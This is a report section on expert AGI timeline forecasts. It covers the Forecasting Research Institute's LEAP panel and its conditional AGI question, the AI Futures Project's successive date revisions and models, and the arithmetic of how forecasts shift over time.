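In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute sends the same people a new survey about AI roughly every month and plans to do so for at least three years. None of the forecasts discussed earlier in this report follows the same people for long. AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, Metaculus users come and go, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute also ran, had no second round.

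### Who is on the panel

The institute wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, so it invited highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, people who had worked on leading AI models, and researchers at policy organisations. Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys. Of these, 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. Twenty of the industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

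The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public, most of whom had put a lot of effort into the institute's earlier studies. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, superforecasters $1,000, and members of the public about $8 per survey. The institute also awards prizes for accurate forecasts and good written explanations. In the first three surveys, or "waves", the median expert spent 44 minutes on each one and the median superforecaster spent 90.

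Of the 4,013 people on the institute's expanded recruitment list, 280 (7%) completed a survey. The response rate ranged from about 3.5% for people in industry to 11% for people in policy. The overall rate was about half what AI Impacts achieved in 2023, though LEAP asks for a much larger commitment. Most of the other 59 experts, who were not on the list, probably joined because someone already invited had recommended them.

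Panelists differed from invitees in two ways that could affect their forecasts. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of invitees, under a broad definition that includes anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. About 8% worked at a top AI laboratory, compared with 18% of invitees. The institute corrects for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups so that the panel resembles the invitation list in age, experience, affiliation and several other traits.

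In the first three waves, this weighting typically didn't change the median forecast, and it never moved a median by more than 0.38 standard deviations. The four kinds of experts also gave similar forecasts, so the results don't depend much on the mix of professions. As with AI Impacts' demographic checks, weighting can't correct for opinions that don't correlate with an observable trait.

### Changed minds and changed samples

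Surveying the same panel repeatedly lets researchers separate changes of opinion from changes in who responds. Suppose six of ten experts expect AGI in 2050 and four expect it in 2070, for an average of 2058. A year later, two of those who said 2070 have dropped out, and two newcomers say 2040. The average is now 2052, although nobody has changed their mind. With a panel, researchers can see this by comparing only the eight people who answered both times, whose average hasn't moved. They couldn't make that comparison if they surveyed new people each time.

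The comparison also shows whether many people changed their forecasts a little or a few changed them a lot, and whether large changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out.

The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves and by another 4% by the third. Those who stay may be more interested in AI than those who leave, and may update their forecasts differently. Taking part could also make panelists' opinions change differently from those of similar experts outside the panel, because panelists spend hours a year thinking about AI and can compare their forecasts with everyone else's when the institute publishes the results.

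### The AGI question

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in Wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists, and the year they would expect this to happen if it does. The main text of the institute's summary defines AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The standard for human performance is fixed at 2025 levels, so professionals who get better at their jobs by using AI won't make AGI harder to reach.

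The footnote's definition instead requires the system to beat the best humans at the great majority of such tasks, and sets no limit on cost. The summary doesn't reconcile the two. Panelists more likely used the longer definition, since it appears beside the results and has the detail a forecaster would need.

Neither definition is strictly harder to meet. A cheap system that outperformed 95% of professionals in every occupation, but not the very best, would meet the longer definition and fail the one in the footnote. A system that beat the best people at nearly everything but cost twenty times as much as they do would meet the footnote's definition and fail the longer one. So if panelists did answer the footnote's version, we can't tell whether the longer one would have led to earlier or later dates.

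The median expert put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 80% and, assuming it happens, the median year at 2050. The superforecasters' median probability was also 80%, and their median year was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had put advanced AI 14 years later than AI experts did, though the question and many of the people were different.

### From conditional dates to overall dates

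Panelists gave their years on the assumption that the panel will agree before 2100. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 0.8 gives the overall chance of agreement by each year.

| By | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

Dividing an overall probability by 0.8 gives the matching conditional probability. An overall 50% corresponds to a conditional 62.5%, halfway between the 50% point in 2050 and the 75% point in 2065. If the probability rises evenly between those dates, the experts' overall median is around 2057 or 2058. An overall 10% corresponds to a conditional 12.5%, which falls at an unknown date before 2039. An overall 90% would require a conditional 112.5%, so there is no 90% date before 2100. The spread from the 10th to the 90th percentile, used for other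 forecasts, therefore can't be calculated here.

The remaining 20% includes futures in which AGI never arrives or arrives after 2099. It also includes futures in which AGI exists but most panelists don't accept that it does.

Multiplying the medians is only approximate, because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median year. Suppose three experts give probabilities of 95%, 80% and 50% that the panel will agree before 2100. If it does, they put the chances that it will agree by 2050 at 90%, 50% and 20%, in some order. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the true median of the three overall forecasts depends on who gave which answers.

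| Conditional chances by 2050, from the experts who gave 95%, 80% and 50% | Overall chances by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 50%, 20% | 85.5%, 40%, 10% | 40% |
| 50%, 90%, 20% | 47.5%, 72%, 10% | 47.5% |
| 20%, 90%, 50% | 19%, 72%, 25% | 25% |

People who think AGI is likely this century probably also tend to expect it earlier, as in the top row, so 40% by 2050 may be close to the right figure for the panel. The institute could check this by multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median.

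The conditional form will also complicate comparisons with any later round. If the median expert raised the 80% to 95% and kept the same conditional dates, the headline year would still be 2050, but the overall median would move about six years earlier, to around 2052. The headline year could even move later when forecasters think AGI has become more likely. A forecaster who gives 40% by 2050 and 80% by 2100 has a conditional median of 2050. If they raise the second figure to 90% and leave the first at 40%, the conditional chance by 2050 falls from 50% to 44%, and their conditional median moves past 2050, although they think AGI is no less likely to come by then.

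No such comparison is possible yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which summarizes the next wave, covers catastrophes, cybercrime and regulation. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* summarizes wave 10, which ended on 7 July and covered health, wealth and life satisfaction. Neither summary includes a new AGI date. The institute intends to repeat its recurring questions about once a year, so if the AGI question is one of them, a second round would be due in spring 2027. The panel gave its answers before the Metaculus median for AGI shifted to a date more than two years earlier, between June and autumn 2026.

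### What changed among the same people

Wave 8 repeated one question from the summer of 2025, about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists divided 100% probability among levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by impact. The scale has ten levels and is roughly logarithmic, like the earthquake scale. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

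A person's expected level is the sum of each level multiplied by its probability. The Forecasting Research Institute compared these figures for the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, and separately for returning members of the public.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
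| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

An expert who moved 20 percentage points of probability up one level, for example from electricity to agriculture, would raise their expected level by 0.20. The superforecasters moved about twice as far in nine months, which roughly halved the gap between them and the experts.

Individual forecasts moved considerably in both directions, which the averages don't show. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one. If those shares refer to the 264, about 40 people became much more convinced of AI's impact and about 29 became much less so. Surveying different people each time could have shown the rise in the average, but not how many individuals moved in each direction.

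Dropout may have affected the result, because the comparison leaves out about a third of the almost 400 experts and superforecasters who had completed at least one of the first three surveys. If the missing experts had kept their original answers, the experts' average rise would have been closer to 0.13 than 0.20. The average would still have risen unless many of the missing experts had lowered their answers.

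None of this measures a change in arrival dates, because the institute reports no earlier answers to the AGI question to compare with the new ones, even though its summary is titled *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. A panelist could raise their forecast of AI's impact by 2040 because businesses are adopting existing systems quickly, without expecting AGI any sooner, or could bring their AGI date forward from 2070 to 2055 without changing their forecast for 2040. The two forecasts probably move together to some extent, since AGI before 2040 would presumably have an enormous impact. The rise is therefore weak evidence that the panelists' AGI dates moved earlier, and it doesn't show by how many years.

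### Predicting what the panel will say

Panelists answering the AGI question forecast what the panel will agree on, because no official statistic will record whether AGI exists. Murphy and colleagues prefer to settle questions with outside data. Where there are none, they plan to ask the panel for its best estimate when the time comes and score forecasts against that estimate. This avoids a problem with the Metaculus questions, whose outcomes depend on particular tests that someone has to run. But it also makes the answers easy to misreport, as happened when the institute reported the answers to an earlier question.

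In the first wave, panelists read descriptions of three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, in the moderate one it is an effective collaborator, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields. Panelists then predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The experts' average answer was 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, leaving 49% for moderate. The report, published in November 2025, presented the 23% as the probability of rapid progress.

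Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, then worked through it, starting from a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the panel will recognise rapid progress if it happens, and a 20% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

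0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 36%,

well above the forecaster's own 23%.

The share of panelists who choose "rapid" is yet another quantity. In another of titotal's examples, the forecaster expects about 86% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and about 20% if it isn't. The institute scores such answers by squared error, so the best answer is the average of the two shares weighted by their probabilities, about 35%. If it scored them by absolute error, the best answer for a forecaster with the same view of progress would be 20%, the share in the more likely case.

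Working backwards from the published 23% is just as uncertain. If panelists expected shares of 86% and 20%, an answer of 23% would imply only about a 5% chance of rapid progress. If they expected shares of 80% and 5%, the same answer would imply a 24% chance. The survey didn't collect these expectations, so nobody can recover the panelists' probabilities from their answers.

It is also unclear which question panelists thought they were answering. The scenario descriptions fill most of three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted misreading it, and titotal suspects that many others did too. Panelists who simply gave their own probability of rapid progress would have made the original report more accurate by accident.

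The institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of its authors, defended the design to titotal with the example of Bob, a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Karger argued that it is still useful to learn what Bob thinks his peers will say, and that the institute can reward him for getting it right. He also said that the report's five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence, so an error in one question has little effect on them.

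In reply, titotal said that one answer can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. Someone who gives a 50% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" may be unsure about AI, or may think the panelists will answer at random. The institute could solve this by asking for both the forecaster's own probability and a prediction about the panel, and it could still score the second answer. The correction fixed the description of the result, but the 23% still can't be used as a probability of anything resembling AGI by 2030.

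The 2026 AGI question is better in one respect, because respondents give a probability instead of a share of panelists. But it still concerns whether most panelists agree that AGI exists, and they might do so years after it arrives or before it does. The institute's heading for the result gives 2050 as the median date for AGI without mentioning the panel or the condition.

The panel's mistakes may not matter much for the 80% figure, since it would have decades to recognise them, but they affect the early dates more. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI will exist by the mid-2030s, and a 10% chance that the panel will be wrong whether or not it exists. The chance that the panel says AGI exists is then 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10, or 18%, and half of that comes from false alarms. As a forecast of AGI itself, 2039 would be too early if many panelists reasoned this way, and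 too late if they mostly expected their colleagues to be slow to agree.

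## The AI Futures Project's revisions

LEAP follows the same few hundred people, but the Forecasting Research Institute has published only one round of AGI dates from them. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a small research group, have given AGI dates under their own names for years and usually explain their reasons for each change.

### Two forecasters since 2018

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project collected the AGI medians that the two gave over the years. The last two rows of this table are later updates.

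| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 from December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027, then 2028 from February | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
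| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | – |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives only the size of the April change, about a year and a half for each, so those two dates are approximate. Kokotajlo's August date comes from a reader who quoted his online forecast in a comment on the project's blog.

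Kokotajlo's earliest forecasts are rough. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and Lifland later guessed that this meant a median of about 2070. The November 2020 figure is for a "point of no return", after which people can no longer change how AI turns out, and this may not coincide with AGI. But Kokotajlo's AI median was 2029 by August 2021, so most of the drop from 2050 probably reflects a real change in his forecast.

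Lifland began with later dates partly because he suspected that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards early ones. In 2021 he gave a bit more than a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. By July 2022 he had raised this to about 20%, after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated AI's progress on two benchmarks, including one in mathematics. He says he has forgotten the reasons for some later changes. In 2024 he moved his forecast from 2038 to 2035, which he thinks was at least partly because he was spending time around people with earlier dates.

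Kokotajlo's median fell to 2027 around the time he joined OpenAI in 2022. It didn't change for two years, so the forecast date got closer as time passed. In January 2025 it was about two and a half years away. By January 2026 it was almost five years away, slightly further than in December 2022.

### The model behind the dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described in detail how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent during 2027. The AI Futures Project published a forecasting model alongside the scenario, and replaced that model with the AI Futures Model in December 2025.

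The new model starts from measurements by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates a system's "time horizon", the length of coding task it can complete with a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The forecasters project the trend in time horizons forward and guess how long a time horizon an Automated Coder would need. They define this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

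The model then estimates how much automated coding speeds up AI research and how quickly AI systems acquire "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. It uses these estimates to derive a rough date for TED-AI, the group's definition of AGI. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so each forecaster gives ranges for them. Running the model many times with values drawn from those ranges produces a distribution of dates.

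Changing the model moved the dates by years. With Lifland's inputs set to their median values, the old model put a superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone than an Automated Coder, in January 2027. The new one put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the five-year difference as follows:

- about two years came from a smaller estimated benefit from partly automated research, including corrections for diminishing returns and a bug;
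- about one year came from slower projected growth in computing power and staff;
- about one year came from counting the computing power that experiments need;
- about one year came from new values for other inputs.

The AI Futures Project writes that improvements to its forecasting model changed its views more than new evidence about AI did. Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved from 2031 to 2035 during 2025, which he attributes largely to corrections to the old model and early results from the new one.

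Both forecasters adjusted the new model's results. Lifland moved the median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90% date from 2062 to 2085, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but put more probability at both ends. He gave roughly a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. The second figure implies a 90% date before 2050, but Ord puts the 90% date in Kokotajlo's published distribution after 2050. A few percentage points can move that date by decades when so little probability is spread over so many years.

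### Four dates for one milestone

The group publishes four kinds of result that are easy to confuse: the most likely year (the mode), the median year, the model's output when every input is set to its median, and the "all-things-considered" forecast. The last is the forecaster's own judgment after adjusting the model's results, and it also has a mode and a median.

An invented forecast from January 2025 shows how far apart the first two can be.

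| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4% | 4% |
| 2026 | 10% | 14% |
| 2027 | 16% | 30% |
| 2028 | 12% | 42% |
| 2029 | 9% | 51% |
| 2030–2034 | 22% | 73% |
| 2035–2049 | 17% | 90% |
| 2050 or later, or never | 10% | 100% |

This forecaster's most likely year is 2027, although they think there is a 70% chance that the milestone will not arrive by the end of that year. Their median is late 2029. The later years together have a lot of probability, but each is less likely than 2027. If a newspaper reported the most likely year, 2027, and a year later reported the median, 2029, readers would see a two-year delay even though the forecast hadn't changed.

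The mode can also stay the same when the forecast changes. If the forecaster moved five percentage points of probability from 2028 to the 2040s, the median would move about a year later, to late 2030, but the most likely year would still be 2027.

A single run with every input set to its median can give a different result from the median of all the runs. Suppose a milestone needs two stages of work, and each is equally likely to take one, two or six years. Setting both stages to their median of two years gives a total of four years. The nine equally likely combinations give totals of 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, with a median of seven. The median is higher because at least one stage takes six years in five of the nine combinations, a possibility that the single run at median settings leaves out.

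### How news reports overstated the delay

In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario's timing was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues say that 2027 was their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

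Several newspapers then compared 2027 with the new model's output at median settings, and The Washington Post also compared it with new medians that Kokotajlo had posted on Twitter. According to the AI Futures Project, The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror also mistook the dates on the model's website for Kokotajlo's, but the site used Lifland's inputs by default. Lifland expected later dates, so this mistake made the delay look even longer.

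Kokotajlo's median AGI date moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a shift of about two and a half years. However, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2034, almost three times as far. The article appeared in October 2026, two months after Kokotajlo had published a median of November 2028.

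The group accepts some of the blame, because it hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs by default and wrote to the general contact address of each publication. Only one replied, denying that anything was wrong.

### The move earlier in April 2026

On 2 April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project lists four main reasons:

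- METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements, with a faster trend.
- The group added results for new models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.
- The forecasters shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon currently takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
- Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years of human work to one.

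The last change, cutting the requirement to a third, rests on a judgment about a single system, but it probably explains less than half of Kokotajlo's shift of roughly a year and a half. It saves about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at four months per doubling. In his model, later doublings come faster, which would make the saving smaller. The shorter doubling time matters more because it speeds up every remaining step.

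Unlike the changes in 2025, the April revision was mostly a response to new evidence about AI. The group also cited the commercial success of coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, was earning revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release.

### Coding speedup and revenue as inputs

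METR's time horizons have a serious weakness as a forecasting tool, because nobody knows how long a task an AI must handle before a company could do without programmers. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive. One uses the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

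They also describe a simple version of the uplift method that needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI currently makes coding twice as fast, the speedup minus one doubles every 5 months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to a speedup of 20. Subtracting one makes sense because a speedup of 1 means AI isn't helping.

The speedup minus one is therefore 1 today and has to reach 19. After 5 months it is 2, after 10 months 4, after 15 months 8 and after 20 months 16. The exact wait is

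5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months,

which leads from mid-August 2026 to May 2028, the date the authors give. The same formula shows which inputs matter most.

| Speedup now | Doubling time | Speedup needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | May 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

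The full model's median requirement is a speedup of 32, and using it instead of 20 adds less than four months. The present speedup and its growth matter far more, and the evidence for both is poor. METR measured a speedup between 1.04 and 1.2, but believes this is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4, which is probably too high because employees may overestimate how much their company's product helps them.

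The growth rate comes largely from the same company's surveys. They suggest that the speedup rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the speedup minus one grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. The authors lengthen the doubling time to 3.5 months because the model in the later survey, Mythos Preview, was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's trend. According to a footnote from the AI Futures Project, the 1.25 is a median among 30 of the company's heaviest users of Claude Code, while the 4 is a geometric mean from a later survey. Some of the apparent growth could therefore come from the change in statistic or respondents. Kokotajlo uses a doubling time of 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who think growth is slower.

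The revenue method has a different weakness. The AI Futures Project found that revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. It extrapolates from this relationship to estimate the revenue of a company with an Automated Coder. Readers objected that revenue can grow because more businesses adopt AI, or because of how deals are financed, without AI becoming more capable. The project acknowledges that other factors affect revenue, and it gives uplift the most weight.

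Kokotajlo found it striking that estimates based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he guessed the important inputs for all three. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admit they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland had seen the simple uplift results before he chose his own uplift inputs.

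### How differently the three forecasters spread their probability

The August charts give the fullest set of dates. These are the all-things-considered forecasts for an Automated Coder, along with Lifland's from December 2025.

| Forecast | 10% date | Median | 90% date | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2032 | 2085 | About 58 years |
| Lifland, August 2026 | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | About 43 years |
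| Halstead, August 2026 | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 23 years |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | About 3 years |

In August, the three forecasters nearly agreed on the earliest plausible dates, and their medians were within about two years of one another, but their 90% dates were up to forty years apart. Lifland's 10% date had barely moved since December, while his median had moved two and a half years earlier and his 90% date almost fifteen years earlier.

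Kokotajlo's median is six months earlier than the simple extrapolation because the full model allows growth to accelerate as AI automates more of its own development. He also moved the model's date one month earlier because of how closely events had followed AI 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had compared AI 2027's pace with actual progress.

Brendan Halstead, who was publishing a forecast for the first time, thought the model's forecast was overconfident. With Halstead's inputs, the model gave an Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead cut these to 60% and 80%, partly because the difficulty of making AI trustworthy might slow the growth in uplift, and partly because a model of this kind always leaves something out.

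The cut of about ten percentage points roughly doubled the chance of arrival after January 2035, from a little over 10% to 20%, and moved the 90% date from shortly after January 2035 to January 2050. This shift comes from Halstead's general distrust of the model, and no calculation supports 80% over 75% or 85%. The 90% date therefore depends much more on the forecaster's temperament than the 10% date does.

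Lifland and Kokotajlo have discussed the same evidence for years without agreeing. Their AGI medians were 31 years apart in 2021, three in April 2025 and four in January 2026. Lifland wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that much of their difference over automated coding is intuition. When Kokotajlo pictures coding agents continuing to improve, he expects full automation in 2027 or 2028, and Lifland expects it to take longer. They differ about the years after that mainly because Kokotajlo expects AI's research taste to improve faster than Lifland does. After the August update, a reader pointed out that their medians still weren't converging as Kokotajlo's date approached, which Lifland called "somewhat concerning" in the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

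### A new assumption from August 2026

With the August update, the group also began to assume in every forecast that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, it had not been clear about whether its dates allowed for events such as a government ordering AI companies to slow down. Its technical documents implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed the opposite.

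Like the condition in LEAP's AGI question, this assumption can make a forecaster's published median earlier than their overall median. Someone who had allowed for a government-ordered slowdown would now leave out that delay, so their date would move earlier without any change in their beliefs.

Between April and August, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from mid-2028 to November 2027, and Lifland's moved from mid-2030 to January 2030. Readers can't tell how much of either change came from the new assumption, because the group hasn't said which forecasters had previously allowed for a slowdown. The assumption changed nothing for anyone who had always ignored that possibility. The group describes its dates as only slightly earlier, so even a modest effect could account for much of the shift. The August dates also aren't comparable with forecasts like Metaculus's, whose users have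 to allow for anything that might delay AGI.

### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, the group moved its dates again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4% even in the model with Kokotajlo's inputs.

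All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff, to arrive in 2027. In August, the earliest median was Kokotajlo's, at the end of 2028. The authors now give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, compared with Kokotajlo's 23% in August. Their medians for TED-AI therefore fall on both sides of the start of 2028. The new forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the authors call for one. This assumption makes them roughly comparable with the August forecasts.

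The AI Futures Project used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Projecting the recent pace of progress forward in a straight line gave July 2027 with the inputs at median settings, or September 2027 after allowing for uncertainty. Extending the uplift that employees report gave mid-2028. They also kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times by November 2026, and these gave a median of February 2027. That date depends on a small minority of runs, which were unlikely under the model. Selecting the runs that match reality is a reasonable repair if the model failed because its inputs were wrong, but a poor one if its structure was wrong, and they couldn't establish which was the case. They published quickly and warned that there might be errors.

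Karthik Tadepalli, who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then argued that forecasters had reacted too strongly. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that Anthropic had probably also increased the computing power it uses for experiments. If that computing power grew at twice its usual rate, this alone could make overall progress about 1.24 times as fast.

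Tadepalli also doubts the speedups that employees report, which had reached 12 times in informal polls at Anthropic. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each researcher even 7 times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the newest AI instead of going back to an older model. By the same calculation, that implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times. The comparison isn't exact, since the OpenAI researchers would still have had the older AI, but it suggests that people's estimates are much lower when they have to say what they would give up to keep the AI.

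The criticism is strongest for TED-AI, an AI that outperforms experts at nearly all mental work, including in fields where training data are hard to collect. METR's report concerns how fast AI is automating AI research, and it provides no evidence about how easily an excellent AI researcher could become a TED-AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that dates should move earlier, but he is more cautious than the group even about the nearer milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of reaching it in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

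## What shifts in the dates and in the spread mean

The AI Futures Project usually explains why its dates have moved. Most surveys and forecasting sites publish only the new dates, so readers have to work out what a change means. Some of the change may come simply from the passing of time.

### When time passes and AGI doesn't arrive

Suppose that at the start of 2025 a forecaster is sure that AGI will arrive by 2065 and thinks every year until then equally likely. By the start of 2029 AGI hasn't arrived, and the forecaster has learned nothing else about it. They rule out the four years that have passed and spread their probability over the remaining 36.

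| | Stated in 2025 | Stated in 2029 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% date | 2029 (4 years ahead) | 2032.6 (3.6 years ahead) | 3.6 years later |
| Median | 2045 (20 years ahead) | 2047 (18 years ahead) | 2 years later |
| 90% date | 2061 (36 years ahead) | 2061.4 (32.4 years ahead) | 0.4 years later |

All three dates have moved later, although the forecaster has heard no bad news about AI. The spread has also narrowed from 32 to 28.8 years.

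The same calculation works for a curve of any shape. If F(s) is the probability that the old forecast gave to arrival by now, and F(t) is the probability it gave to arrival by some later year, the new probability for that later year is

[F(t) − F(s)] / [1 − F(s)].

When a forecast's 10% date passes without AGI arriving, the old 19% date becomes the new 10% date, the old 55% date becomes the new median, and the old 91% date becomes the new 90% date.

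How far the dates move depends on the shape of the probability curve. In 2025, a forecaster who gave AGI a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year, if it hadn't arrived already, would have put the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles at 2028, 2045 and 2091. After four years without AGI, this forecaster would still give the next year a 3.4% chance, so every date would move four years later, to 2032, 2049 and 2095.

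A forecaster who treats each year without AGI as evidence that the problem is hard will move their median date even later. Laplace's rule, which some members of Samotsvety had used, gave a median of 2090 at the end of 2022, 68 years away. After four more years without AGI, it gives 2098, 72 years away, so the median date moves two years later for each year that passes.

A forecaster's view can therefore change even if their median date doesn't. If the first forecaster still gives a median of 2045 in 2029, something other than the passage of time has influenced them, because their old forecast now implies only a 44% chance of AGI by 2045.

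Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060, but respondents became more optimistic than that one-year change suggests. The 2016 forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, which implies about a 7% chance by 2022 if the probability rose evenly. Learning only that HLMI hadn't arrived by 2022 would have moved the 2016 median to the original 53% date, around 2064. The actual 2022 median was about four years earlier than that.

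### Changes a forecaster shouldn't be able to predict

A forecaster shouldn't expect their probability that AGI will arrive by a fixed year, such as 2035, to rise or fall on average. If they expect to give a higher probability next month, averaged over everything they might learn by then, they already have reason to give a higher one today.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035, and a company is about to release a new model. The forecaster thinks there is a 1/4 chance that the model will be impressive enough to raise their probability to 50%. Otherwise they will lower it to 23.3%. The average is

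1/4 × 50% + 3/4 × 23.3% = 30%,

so the forecast is consistent. If they planned to go down only to 28% after a disappointing release, the average would be 33.5%, and they should say 33.5% now.

The foreseeable drop in probability when AGI does not arrive is consistent with the rule. In the first example, the probability of AGI by 2045 falls from 50% to 44.4% if AGI does not arrive before 2029. But there was also a 10% chance that AGI would arrive in those four years, which would have raised the probability to 100%. Averaging 100% and 44.4% with weights of 10% and 90% gives the original 50%.

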